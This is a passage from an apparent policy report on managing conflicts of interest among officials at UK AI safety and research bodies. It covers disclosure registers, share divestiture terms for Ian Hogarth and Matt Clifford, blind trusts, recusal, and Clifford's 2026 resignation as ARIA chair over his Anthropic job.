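Other public bodies had problems like DSIT's. For its 2024 report, the National Audit Office surveyed 35 public bodies and examined six of them closely. It concluded that government had well-established systems for managing ministers' conflicts of interest, but that many bodies lacked an effective system for civil servants and other officials.

In the survey, 91% of bodies required annual declarations from senior staff, and 40% required declarations from all staff. But none of the six bodies could show that it routinely checked whether staff declarations were complete, and only one checked that officials had carried out agreed mitigations, such as selling shares.

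Accounting officers are supposed to review senior civil servants' declarations personally, but they did so in only 36% of the departments and agencies surveyed. About 71% of all the bodies surveyed had no data on how many staff complied. Only one body reported punishing anyone in the previous year, in two cases of serious misconduct.

The most important finding for an AI testing body is that what staff declare rarely reaches the people running the work. Only nine of the 35 bodies shared junior staff's declarations with their immediate teams, and project leaders seldom had to ask about conflicts when assembling a team. At AISI, the personnel office might know that an engineer holds options in a laboratory, but the person assigning engineers to test that laboratory's model might not. The obvious solution is for the head of each evaluation to ask everyone on it about their ties to the developer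 before work starts. Government purchasing teams already do something similar, and the auditors found their controls stronger.

Better systems don't have to be expensive. One of the six bodies used Google Forms, and another built its register with standard Microsoft software that reminded staff and managers to complete it. Management pressure also helps. In 2023 only 31% of line managers at the Environment Agency had reviewed their staff's declarations as required, but a year later, after a push to improve, 76% had.

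The auditors did not look for undisclosed conflicts, so we cannot tell from their report how often weak systems led to biased decisions. They recommended that the Cabinet Office set a clear minimum standard and that all staff make a declaration each year. The government first responded that it would "consider carefully" the recommendations (Gould, 2024, *Public Sector*).

### Whether disclosure reduces bias

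*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, points out that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The usual argument for disclosure is that people who know about an adviser's interest can allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins.

Some participants acted as clients, who estimated how much money was in each jar and earned more for accurate estimates. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely before suggesting a value to the client. Some advisers earned more when their clients were accurate. The rest earned more when their clients guessed high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, and the experimenters told some clients about this incentive.

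On average, advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Clients who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than clients who did not know, and their advisers earned more than advisers whose conflict was hidden.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel that a warning gives them moral permission to exaggerate, or they may exaggerate more because they expect the client to discount what they say. A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found support for both. It also found that clients discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice.

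Results from later experiments differ on how general the problem is. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make bias worse, and that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is unlikely to help a government that has only one institute with early access to the models.

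Other researchers have found that feedback, sanctions and social norms limit the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the more favourable experiments, arguing that disclosure works best in the laboratory when it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own result, since he helped to run the original experiment, but the point applies well to AI testing, where a biased official may sincerely believe their own advice.

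In the coin experiments, clients could do nothing about a conflict except discount the advice, whereas in government a permanent secretary can make an official sell the shares or stay out of the decision. A public register also lets journalists and MPs ask why this has not happened, and an appointee who expects such questions has a reason to sell early. The experiments therefore give little reason to oppose registers, but good reason not to let an official mention an interest at the start of a meeting and then advise as usual. A minister in that meeting should get a second opinion from someone with no tie to the company.

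### Judging a register

The following questions can help a reader decide whether an AI safety body's register is adequate:

1. Does it cover everyone with real influence over testing? This includes the director, the technical leaders and outside advisers as well as the chair.
2. Did it appear when the person started work? A month's delay is reasonable, but sixteen months is not.
3. Does it name every holding in an AI company, including options, stakes held through funds and shares held through the official's own business?
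4. Does it show roughly how much each holding is worth?
5. Does it include unpaid roles and recent past ones, with dates? Clifford's place at Hakluyt Capital was both unpaid and, by February 2025, in the past.
6. If the department has left out interests that it considers irrelevant, does it explain who made that judgement and on what grounds?
7. Does it set out a mitigation for each conflict and confirm that the official has carried it out?
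8. Do changes appear within weeks, especially a new job or an agreement to take one?
9. Does it match other public records? Company filings, fund websites and colleagues' registers take an hour or two to check and may reveal a missing role or a shared investment.

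## Selling shareholdings

The most thorough remedy for an official who has declared shares in an AI company is to sell them, because the official then makes no money when the company's model does well in a test. But many AI companies are private and their shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so an official who agrees to sell on the day of appointment may still own the shares a year later.

### Why private AI shares are hard to sell

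Owners of listed shares can normally sell them within seconds at a public price, but owners of private shares have to find a buyer and agree on a price. Private companies also commonly reserve the right to approve the buyer or to let existing shareholders buy first, for ordinary reasons such as keeping shares away from competitors. This puts an official who is selling shares in an AI laboratory in the awkward position of asking it for a favour shortly before judging its models.

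Shares in a private company may not have a single price. *Anthropic stock*, a page on the private-share marketplace Forge, lists three prices for shares that Anthropic issued in its May 2026 funding round: $589.01, $50.48 and $20.93. The cheaper shares probably went to investors who were converting earlier loans. An agreement to sell "at the latest valuation" would have to specify which price applied.

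A partner in a venture capital firm cannot sell a fund's shares alone, because the fund owns them on behalf of its investors. Dina (2026), citing CNBC, reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at its listing price. A Menlo partner who joined AISI could not order the firm to sell, and the foundations and endowments with money in the fund would have good reason to object if it sold. The partner could give up their own share of the profit on Anthropic, or leave the firm.

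Laboratory staff usually receive part of their pay as shares or options that "vest", or become theirs, over several years, and they cannot sell them before then. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 over AI safety, told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. Resigning ended that financial interest completely, but few people will give up so much. A department should refuse any arrangement that lets a candidate's laboratory shares go on vesting during a spell in government, because the official's stake would grow while he or she tested the company's models.

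Vested options can also be a problem, because an employee of a private company may have to pay the exercise price, and sometimes tax, before finding anyone to buy the shares. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*.

Ian Hogarth had to sell his Anthropic shares while the company was still private. The shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, so an official could now sell them much more easily, once any temporary ban on sales by early shareholders had ended.

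### Hogarth's agreement

Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and several other AI start-ups. When he became chair of the taskforce, he and the permanent secretary agreed terms that took effect on 14 June 2023. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, his official register, sets out the main terms.

The central term was that Hogarth would not hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work. Officials decided that four companies were in scope: Anthropic, which builds frontier models; Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion; Conjecture, which worked on AI safety; and Lakera, which sold software to protect AI systems from attack. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients, although officials had judged it out of scope. The register does not include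 his reason for selling, but Faculty works for government bodies, so his stake could have raised questions whenever the state hired the company.

He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than their value at the time of sale. This was meant to ensure that he received "no economic benefit for events subsequent to his appointment", though he kept any earlier gains. A chair who advises ministers on AI might influence an AI company's value, and if he had sold at the market price, he could also have profited from delaying the sale.

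The drawback of a fixed price is that the buyer gains from any later rise in value. The register does not name the buyers or give the dates of the sales. There is no sign that Hogarth sold to a friend or business partner, but the department could have ruled this out by confirming that the buyers had no connection to him. He could instead have sold at the market price and given the difference to charity, so that neither he nor the buyer gained from the rise. British tax law can also treat a sale below market value as a sale at market value, so an official might owe tax on a profit he never received. A department should check this before insisting on an old price.

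Instead of selling his Stability AI shares, Hogarth "made arrangements such that he will receive no personal financial gain" from them. The register does not describe the arrangements or the reason for them. He may have been unable to find a buyer, or the company may have refused to approve one. If he gave up all the proceeds, he had no reason to care about the share price, but if he gave up only the gains, he could still have lost money when the shares fell, as Moncef Slaoui could on his GSK shares.

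Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information from his role with outside interests. The recusal seems too narrow for the period before he had sold all his holdings. According to The New York Times, he sold his Anthropic stake after he joined, so he owned part of the company while chairing a body that was seeking access to its models. The published terms would have excluded him from decisions about buying from Anthropic, but not from decisions about testing its models. The fixed price gave some protection during this time, since he could not profit if the shares rose in value.

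He remained a general partner at his venture capital firm, Plural. The agreement allowed him to continue his normal business if he stayed out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. It extended this to "any direct economic interest in such companies", except where he was a passive minority investor in a fund. The wording leaves it unclear whether he had to give up any profit or only stay out of the related decisions. If he only had to stay out of decisions, he could have made money from Plural's stake in a company that the institute tested.

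His register also lists him as a director of Oriole Networks, which develops optical links for AI data centres. The institute has no reason to test such equipment, but the company's prospects depend partly on how fast AI grows, which in turn depends a little on what he tells governments as the institute's chair. Selling shares in the laboratories does not remove an investor's wider interest in the industry's success.

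### What happens to a £100,000 stake

To see how much the terms matter, suppose an official owned Anthropic shares worth £100,000 when appointed in June 2023. The price nearest that date is $11.23 a share, which investors paid in the funding round of 23 May 2023, valuing the company at $4.55 billion, according to Forge. The latest price is $114.44, from early trading on 4 December 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's Chinese-language report *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

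The two prices are not directly comparable, because Anthropic appears to have split each share into ten between its May 2026 funding round and its listing. The May valuation of $965 billion, at $589.01 a share, implies about 1.6 billion shares. Dina gives a value of $1.6 trillion at $88.91 a share on 20 November, which implies about 18 billion shares. The company sold fewer than 1.5 billion new shares when it listed, too few to explain the increase. One share from 2023 is therefore equivalent to about ten today, which are worth about $1,144 at the latest price, or 102 times what investors paid in May 2023.

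| What the official does | Price per original share | Value of the stake | Gain since appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at the fixed June 2023 price | $11.23 | £100,000 | None |
| Sells in late October 2023 at the price new investors were paying | $30.00 | £267,000 | £167,000 |
| Keeps the shares until December 2025, then sells | $140.97 | £1.26 million | £1.16 million |
| Never sells | $1,144.40 | £10.19 million | £10.09 million |

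The December 2025 row shows the result if the official had held the shares until the end of Hogarth's published term. It uses the price from Anthropic's last funding round before then, in September 2025. All the figures assume that the official's shares carried the same rights as those sold in May 2023 and converted one for one into ordinary shares. They exclude tax, fees and exchange-rate changes.

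These figures allow for dilution because they follow the price of a single share. Each time Anthropic issues new shares, each existing share represents a smaller part of the company. Between October 2023 and March 2024, for example, the company's valuation rose from $14.55 billion to $18.4 billion while the main share price stayed at $30. At the latest price, and with the same number of shares as on 20 November, the company is worth about 450 times its May 2023 valuation. Multiplying the £100,000 stake by 450 would give £45 million, more than four times the stake's true value.

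The value of an unsold stake also swings sharply. In late November Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). At that price the stake would have been worth about £6.6 million. On 4 December the shares reached a record $124.17, which would have made the stake worth about £11.1 million. Within minutes the official would have lost nearly £900,000. Someone with so much money at risk would struggle to treat a worrying test result for an Anthropic model as a purely technical matter.

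The hypothetical stake may be close in size to Hogarth's own. *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic για να δουλέψει στον Σούνακ* (Τζαγκαράκη, 2026) reports that he said on the broadcaster Amol Rajan's podcast that selling his Anthropic shares had cost him at least $10 million. At prices from the week of the listing, a stake worth about $115,000 to $140,000 in June 2023 would have grown by $10 million.

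### Clifford's freeze

Matt Clifford kept most of his shares when he became the Prime Minister's AI opportunities adviser in January 2025, but during the appointment he could not make new investments in certain companies or take part in decisions to invest or sell stakes in them. According to DSIT, the restrictions applied to any company with a significant part of its business in AI applications, model training, AI safety tools, digital skills or computing infrastructure.

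Clifford also could not change the size of his existing holdings without the permanent secretary's written agreement. If the permanent secretary allowed a sale, they would decide whether he could keep any gain above the holding's value on the day before his appointment began. The terms also barred him from changing his stake in any fund where he was a passive minority investor and had more than an estimated £2,500 in any one company through the fund.

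An official whose shares are frozen can still get richer if the company does well. Clifford, for example, owned shares in the San Francisco Compute Company, and his job was to advise on policies that included expanding Britain's computing power. The link between British policy and that company's profits is remote, but a freeze would leave the same incentive for an official who owned part of an AI laboratory and helped to test its models.

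The control on gains also has a gap, because it applies only to sales that the permanent secretary approves during the appointment. When his appointment ended, Clifford had to discuss with the permanent secretary whether he had inside information and how it might affect his future investments. For another ten weeks he also had to stay out of investment decisions and give no investment advice to his company, Entrepreneur First. But none of the published terms limited what he could gain by selling his own shares after that. An official who expects prices to rise therefore has a reason to delay selling. In the Anthropic example, waiting until December 2025 would have been worth £1.16 million. Because DSIT withholds the value of Clifford's shareholdings, outsiders cannot calculate what he gained or lost.

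Clifford had to sell one holding, his shares in Faculty. He agreed to use "reasonable endeavours" to do so. If he had not sold them within six months, he and the department would have decided together what to do next. DSIT recorded the sale on 24 February 2025, six weeks after his appointment began.

The price of Clifford's Faculty shares could be no higher than their value when he signed the agreement. This cap works better than Hogarth's fixed price when shares fall, because an official who must charge the old price might be unable to find a buyer. If Faculty had gone 12 months without a valuation, Clifford and the company would have agreed a price and discussed it with the department. An independent valuer would be better, since the seller and the company could both have reasons to prefer a particular figure.

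A freeze is a practical compromise for an adviser like Clifford, with about 40 direct investments, because selling them all could take longer than the appointment. The same arrangement is much less suitable for someone who chooses which models to test or approves the results.

### Why a blind trust does not solve the problem

In a blind trust, an official hands investments to an independent trustee, who manages them without revealing what the trust has bought or sold. The idea is that officials cannot favour the companies they own shares in if they do not know which ones those are. This works reasonably well for listed shares, because the trustee can gradually replace them.

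A blind trust works badly for a stake in a private AI laboratory, because the official knows what went into it and the trustee is no better placed than the official to find a buyer or get the company's consent to a sale. An official who had put Anthropic shares into a trust in June 2023 could reasonably have guessed that they were still there months later, and could have followed their value in the news. For this reason, American rules treat the original assets as the official's own interests until the trustee reports that they have been sold or are worth less than $1,000.

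A department could tell the trustee to sell the AI shares by a set date. That would help an official who does not want to take part in the negotiations, but the conflict would last until the sale was complete.

### The American certificate that defers tax

An official who sells shares after a large rise may owe a lot of tax. In the United States, if the official needs to sell to comply with the conflict rules, the Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which defers the tax until he or she sells the new investment. The official must obtain the certificate before the sale and reinvest the proceeds within 60 days.

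A certificate of divestiture lets an official defer capital gains tax on the sale of shares. Office of Government Ethics rules limit reinvestment of the proceeds to US government debt or diversified funds, so the official cannot move the money from one AI laboratory to another. If an official sold shares for $10 million that originally cost $100,000, the certificate would defer about $2 million of tax at the top federal capital gains rate of 20 per cent, and the official could keep that money invested in the meantime.

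The director of the Office of Government Ethics can refuse a request for a certificate of divestiture if it would bring an "unfair or unintended benefit", according to the office's *Cases in which Certificates of Divestiture will not be issued* (2011). Regulations from the Office of Government Ethics (2021) also give the public access to certificates, so outsiders can find out about a sale that might otherwise remain private.

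Special government employees (SGEs) cannot use the certificate. David Sacks, for example, was an SGE when he sold some of his technology holdings to advise the White House. Excluding SGEs makes sense when they serve a few days a year on a committee and seldom have to sell anything. The exclusion is harder to defend for SGEs in senior AI posts, because a large tax bill makes it more tempting to keep the shares and ask for a waiver. Britain does not appear to offer its officials a similar tax deferral.

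### Whether forced sales put off good candidates

The people who know most about AI often own the most valuable shares, and may refuse a job that requires them to sell. Hogarth told The New York Times that selling was an "expensive" choice, though the right one. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he said. He took the job anyway, but Slaoui said he would have turned his down if he had been forced to sell his GSK shares. These two cases don't show how many other candidates decline before their names become public.

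The objection has become stronger since 2023 because candidates have seen how much money people can miss out on by selling early. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees saw their holdings rise above $10 million when the company listed. AISI cannot offer its director anything close to that amount.

But the fixed price accounts for little of the loss. In the £100,000 example, an official who sells at the June 2023 price is £167,000 worse off than one who sells at the market price in October, but both miss almost all of the £10 million they could have made by never selling. A better sale price would therefore do little to attract someone who is mainly worried about missing the next hundredfold rise.

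That loss was also much less certain in 2023 than it looks now. The official would have received roughly what investors then thought the shares were worth, and could have invested the money elsewhere. Even in April 2024, according to Dina, investors at Bessemer Venture Partners warned in a memo that they could lose some or all of their money in Anthropic if the company missed its targets. The possibility of an enormous gain makes selling painful, but it also makes the official's judgement hard to trust if he or she keeps the shares.

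Hogarth believes that an official who regulates AI should have no financial interest in AI companies, according to *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026). In the podcast interview, he said he sold partly because of the "extreme" corruption and abuse of power he had seen during the pandemic, Τζαγκαράκη reported. He has an interest in presenting his choice as principled, but it also cost him money.

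A department can make selling easier for the official while still removing the conflict. It can begin negotiations before the appointment, so that the candidate gets the current price and does not wait months for the company's consent. If the shares are publicly traded, the official can sell at the market price within days of starting, and nobody needs to fix a price in advance. American-style tax deferral would also help, particularly for people who bought their shares cheaply.

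The department should insist that anyone who helps decide what an AI safety body tests, or how it reports the results, sells their shares, and accept that some good candidates will refuse. A part-time adviser with small stakes in companies the body does not test can usually keep them under a freeze. Ruth Calder, the hypothetical candidate from Laboratory X, would have to sell her £3 million of shares. She could agree a price before signing her contract, get the laboratory's written consent, and start work once the buyer had paid.

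## Recusal and limits on sharing information

Selling shares does not remove a conflict that comes from a current job, a former employer or a close friend. The usual response is recusal, which means staying out of the matters concerned. Departments often also limit what the official may read and pass on. Both measures are easy to introduce and let the official stay in post, but they depend on someone noticing in time that a routine matter involves the interest.

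### What a working recusal contains

A recusal rule should be written down and should name, wherever possible, the companies and types of decision that the official must leave to others. The terms DSIT published for Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's AI opportunities adviser, included both a clear rule and a vague one. The clear rule kept him out of every public sector procurement decision, whoever the bidder was. Anyone can recognise a procurement decision, so colleagues could have enforced this. The vague rule applied where he had a non-financial interest, and kept him out of matters in which it "might suggest a danger of bias". Under that wording, an official has to assess his own bias, perhaps just before a meeting.

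Someone other than the official should check agendas and papers against the trigger before they are sent out, because an official who does the check himself will see the material he may need to be kept from. A board secretary or private secretary can do this using the official's full declaration. The public register may not be enough, since Clifford's entry left out his role at Hakluyt Capital. The screener also needs enough backing from the department to tell a chair to leave the room.

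The terms should name a deputy who takes over when the official is recused and who does not owe their job to that official. This can be awkward to arrange. At ARIA, the research agency that Clifford chaired, the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) has the chair appoint the executive members, apart from the first chief executive. A non-executive member would therefore be a more independent deputy for the chair than the chief executive.

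ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) also offers an alternative to recusal called "validate". The official still makes the decision, but a colleague with no conflict shadows the work and confirms that the official followed due process. This is useful when nobody else has the necessary knowledge, but it is weaker than recusal because a decision can follow every procedure and still favour a friend. For an AI safety test, the colleague would need to rate the model's answers before seeing the official's rating.

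The minutes should record each absence, the reason for it, who took over and whether the official had already seen the papers. UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder, has a similar rule for a different purpose. Under its *Audit and Risk Assurance Committee Terms of Reference* (2025), the chair can ask people to withdraw so that others can speak frankly, and the minutes record the reasons and the outcome. Minutes also let the department count absences. If a director has missed nine of the last twenty important items, recusal is keeping them from much of their job.

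Finally, someone has to review the arrangement regularly. The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council (2026) considers interests at every quarterly meeting, which starts with members confirming or updating theirs. A body that tests new models throughout the year should also check interests before each evaluation, because an official's interests can change while their public post stays the same. In January 2025 officials did not expect Clifford's chairmanship of ARIA to conflict with his work as an adviser, which was reasonable because both were public roles. About eighteen months later they learned that he was going to work for an AI laboratory.

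### Information barriers

An information barrier is much easier to check when it keeps papers from an official than when it bars the official from passing on what he or she knows. A department can keep test results in a restricted folder and see who has opened it, but it cannot listen to the official's conversations with an outside employer. At a testing body, the restricted papers have to include results for that employer's rivals.

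A barrier also does not protect information the official already has. A director whose recusal begins in July still knows the unpublished test results he read from a laboratory in June. He could do harm without revealing them, for example by steering his employer away from a product because he knows that a rival's version failed. The terms should therefore forbid using the information as well as disclosing it.

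Clifford's terms as an adviser dealt with part of this problem by restricting his company, Entrepreneur First, as well as him. The company could not invest in AI companies that he had advised or coached since his appointment. The permanent secretary could lift the restrictions early, but only by confirming in writing that Clifford knew nothing confidential and commercially valuable about government policy in the relevant part of the industry. This is a sensible default because the restrictions stay until someone has considered what the official knows. But to give that confirmation honestly, the permanent secretary would need a record of the papers and meetings Clifford had access to.

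### One supplier or a whole field

Recusal works well when an official has an interest in a single supplier. The supplier's name is on the contract, the decision to renew it falls on a known date, and a colleague can make that decision without disrupting anything else. The official may have to step back from only an hour or two of work a year.

Recusal works badly when a leader's interest covers the public body's whole field, because much of the leader's influence does not come through decisions about named companies. A chair helps decide what the board will discuss, and when a topic is left off the agenda, there is no discussion to withdraw from and no recusal to record. A chair also influences priorities. If a research funder puts more money into cheaper computing for AI, every AI company may benefit, though none of them is named in the board's papers.

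Informal advice is even harder to screen. If a minister phones to ask whether the AI labs can be trusted, there is no agenda for a screener to check. The official could decline to answer, but a leader who cannot discuss the leading companies is of little use to ministers. A narrower recusal can also miss important business. Ian Hogarth's covered purchases from companies in which he held shares, but not tests of their models.

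### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

The best-documented British attempt to manage such a broad interest by recusal took place at ARIA in 2026. ARIA funds ambitious research in many fields, including AI, and does not judge whether AI models are safe to release, but an AI safety body could easily face the same conflict.

Clifford became ARIA's first chair in July 2022. The agency had a five-year budget of £1 billion and had committed roughly £450 million to research programmes by September 2025. The chair does not choose the projects. Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, told the Commons science committee in oral evidence that programme directors select them, and that he was the approver for one programme's proposals.

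The chair has other kinds of power. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) makes the chair responsible for setting the board's priorities and representing its views to the public. Communications between the board and the secretary of state should normally go through the chair. The chair must also ensure that ARIA has a "robust conflict of interest policy", which is awkward if the chair's own conflict is the difficult one.

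Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. According to McDonald (2026), the science minister, they assessed whether they could reduce the actual and perceived conflicts enough for him to remain chair. They decided they could and agreed terms in August with the interim permanent secretary of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

BIST was a new department. The government had broken up DSIT, ARIA's previous sponsor, in July, and MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported that in September it was still not settled where some of DSIT's functions would go. This was a poor time for officials to handle an unusual case, though McDonald did not suggest that the reorganisation affected the assessment.

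Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September. Clifford was to be managing director for international affairs and lead the company's work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack. The job was full-time, as Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* reported, and he planned to stay on as ARIA's chair.

#### The case for letting him stay

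Anthropic said that Clifford would recuse himself from any ARIA business involving the company, and that ARIA and the department had agreed to this. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* that the company also said ARIA's executives decided on purchases and programme spending.

The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, citing Sifted, reported that ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in their commercial discussions and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled these discussions with help from outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall" that kept the information from him.

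These arguments work well for the licence, because it is an identifiable contract with one supplier and other people could manage it without the chair. ARIA's board can have up to 12 members and must have a non-executive majority, so Clifford could not have pushed through a decision alone.

#### The case against

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected on 4 September in a letter that the House of Commons published. She was concerned that someone in a "global lobbying role" would chair a body that invested public money in research, much of it related to AI. She asked what assessment officials had made before agreeing to the arrangement.

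openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026), an opinion article by the campaigner Tom Darling, made a more specific objection. As chair, Clifford could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had been buying start-ups, including the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million.

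Darling's point shows a weakness in any recusal based on the employer's name. Suppose an ARIA paper described a small British biotechnology company that Anthropic was secretly considering buying. ARIA's staff would not know to withhold the paper from Clifford. He might not know about the plan either, in which case he would innocently read the paper and learn something valuable to his employer. If he did know, he could hardly explain his recusal without revealing the plan.

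His two jobs also involved some of the same people. The board normally communicated with a British secretary of state through him, and Anthropic had hired him to deal with governments, including Britain's. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to let a British safety institute test its latest model. There is no evidence that Clifford took part in that decision. But a minister meeting him about ARIA that week might well have wanted to ask about it, and leaving a board meeting would not have prevented that conversation.

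#### The resignation

Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from ARIA's incredible work". According to The Next Web, The Guardian described him as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, while openDemocracy reported his reply that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since MPs can make a job very uncomfortable without asking the person to resign. The Next Web also reported that nobody had accused Clifford of impropriety and that there was no evidence of any.

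The secretary of state, Jonathan Reynolds, asked Clifford to stay as Aria chair until 6 November so that the government could look for a successor. Clifford would still have both jobs for two months, so the department had to write new terms for the same conflict of interest. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reported that Onwurah called the resignation the "right" decision but said that "important questions remain".

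### How the department tightened the terms

On 18 September, McDonald gave Onwurah the new terms and a summary of the August ones. Because the summary may omit details, some terms that appear below only under the second agreement may also have been in the first.

| | Terms agreed in August | Terms until 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| When Clifford had to step out | Decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic | Discussions and decisions that could influence the AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit |
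| Information | Safeguards against using ARIA information to Anthropic's advantage | The same, with sensitive government information kept confidential; ARIA also had to control what it shared |
| Partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic | No specific rule in the summary | None could be agreed, and Clifford had to stay out of papers and discussions about possible ones |
| Anthropic's public profile | No specific rule in the summary | Clifford could not use the chair to support its interests, fundraising or profile |
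| Anthropic's public positions | No specific rule in the summary | Clifford had to consider whether they conflicted with his duties and raise any concerns |
| Oversight | The department kept the terms under review | ARIA reported to the department every fortnight, and its chief executive briefed the board |
| Duration | No end date in the summary | Two months |

The bar on partnerships with the leading AI companies was the strongest addition. It restricted ARIA itself, so nobody had to trust Clifford to recuse himself or worry that a colleague might try to please him. The drawback was that ARIA could not partner with one of these companies even if the research was excellent. That is tolerable for two months but would be a strange permanent rule for a research funder.

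The fortnightly reports were also valuable because they gave the department records that a journalist could request. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders cannot use it to demand the agency's minutes. The Act does cover the department, and the 2023 framework agreement allows it to release information it holds about ARIA, although it might have found grounds to refuse a request for the reports.

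The new recusal wording was stricter in some respects but not all. It covered discussions as well as decisions, including those about the wider AI sector that could help Anthropic, but it applied only if the benefit to Anthropic was "disproportionate". A decision that helped all the leading laboratories equally would arguably have triggered the August rule but not the later one. Someone also had to judge what was disproportionate. The published terms, most of which said what "Mr Clifford should" do, did not name anyone to screen the papers or to chair in his absence.

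McDonald was confident that the new terms were a "comprehensive framework" for a short transition, and he also asked officials to consider how the new department could manage conflicts better. Both positions are defensible, but it is hard to see why a departing chair needed a partnership ban and fortnightly reports if one staying indefinitely had not.

A second committee chair, Liam Byrne of the Business and Trade Committee, had meanwhile written to Reynolds on 7 September (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). He asked which criteria officials had used, how they had weighed the appearance of a conflict, and whether the government would publish its assessments and advice. He also complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation directly. He asked for a reply by 11 September, but the government does not appear to have published one. McDonald's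 letter to Onwurah covers the dates and the mitigations but does not include the August assessment, so the public still cannot see why officials thought the original arrangement would work.

### The Sovereign AI Fund's rule

Recusal is better suited to the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million government fund for British AI companies. Its managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, came from venture capital. Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, told Parliament that Ashman stays out of decisions that may involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests. Ashman had agreed this in detail with DSIT's permanent secretary.

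The fund mainly decides whether to invest in named companies, so a colleague can compare each proposal with a list of Ashman's interests before the meeting. ARIA's staff could not have had a list of Anthropic's private plans. An official also has fewer obligations to a company they once invested in than to a current employer.

The fund also has some outside supervision. Ashman chairs its investment committee, which can approve investments only up to a set limit. Each month the committee reports to the board of a government-owned company, British Technology Investments, and to a separate board that oversees the fund's strategy. Narayan did not say who chairs the committee when Ashman steps out or whether the committee records her absences.

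The rule also needs to cover competitors. If Ashman has a stake in one AI chip company, she has a reason to oppose an investment in its rival, even if the proposal doesn't mention the company she has a stake in. She also still helps shape the fund's general approach, so an interest in many AI companies would create the same difficulty as Clifford's job did.

Williamson's report that Ashman kept an interest in three of the fund's start-ups does not prove that the recusal failed. The fund could properly have backed all three if she had played no part. Publishing the dates of her absences would be an easy way to settle the matter.

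### When a conflict is too large for recusal

McDonald replied without answering Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too large to manage through recusal. A department can answer it for a particular post by listing the decisions the official is likely to face and marking those that would require recusal.

The table does this for the director of a hypothetical body like AISI over three months. It compares three possible interests: shares in the company that stores the body's documents, a part-time job at Laboratory X, and a partnership in a fund with stakes across the AI industry. The refusal to submit a model resembles Anthropic's in September 2026.

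| Decision | Shares in the storage company | Job at Laboratory X | Partner in an AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the document storage contract | Leave | Stay | Stay |
| Approve the test results for X's new model | Stay | Leave | Leave |
| Approve the test results for rival Laboratory Y's model | Stay | Leave | Leave |
| Respond when Y refuses to submit its next model | Stay | Leave | Leave |
| Choose which dangers to test for next year | Stay | Leave | Leave |
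| Advise a minister by telephone on regulating laboratories | Stay | Leave | Leave |
| Award a grant to an AI start-up | Stay | Stay | Leave |
| Hire a head of security | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| **Decisions to leave** | **1 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

A recusal is enough for the director with shares in the storage company but not for the director who works for Laboratory X, who also has to stay out of decisions about Y because a bad result for Y would help X. Ruth Calder, the earlier hypothetical candidate, had a much smaller conflict once she had sold her shares in X and no longer worked there.

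The count of decisions is only a rough guide, since one decision about a dangerous model may matter more than ten about contracts. Some decisions are also much easier for the head to hand over than others. A deputy can approve the test results for X, which arrive as a document on a particular day. It is harder for the head to step aside from choosing which dangers to test for, since that choice may emerge from months of conversations, or from a telephone call with the minister, which may come without warning.

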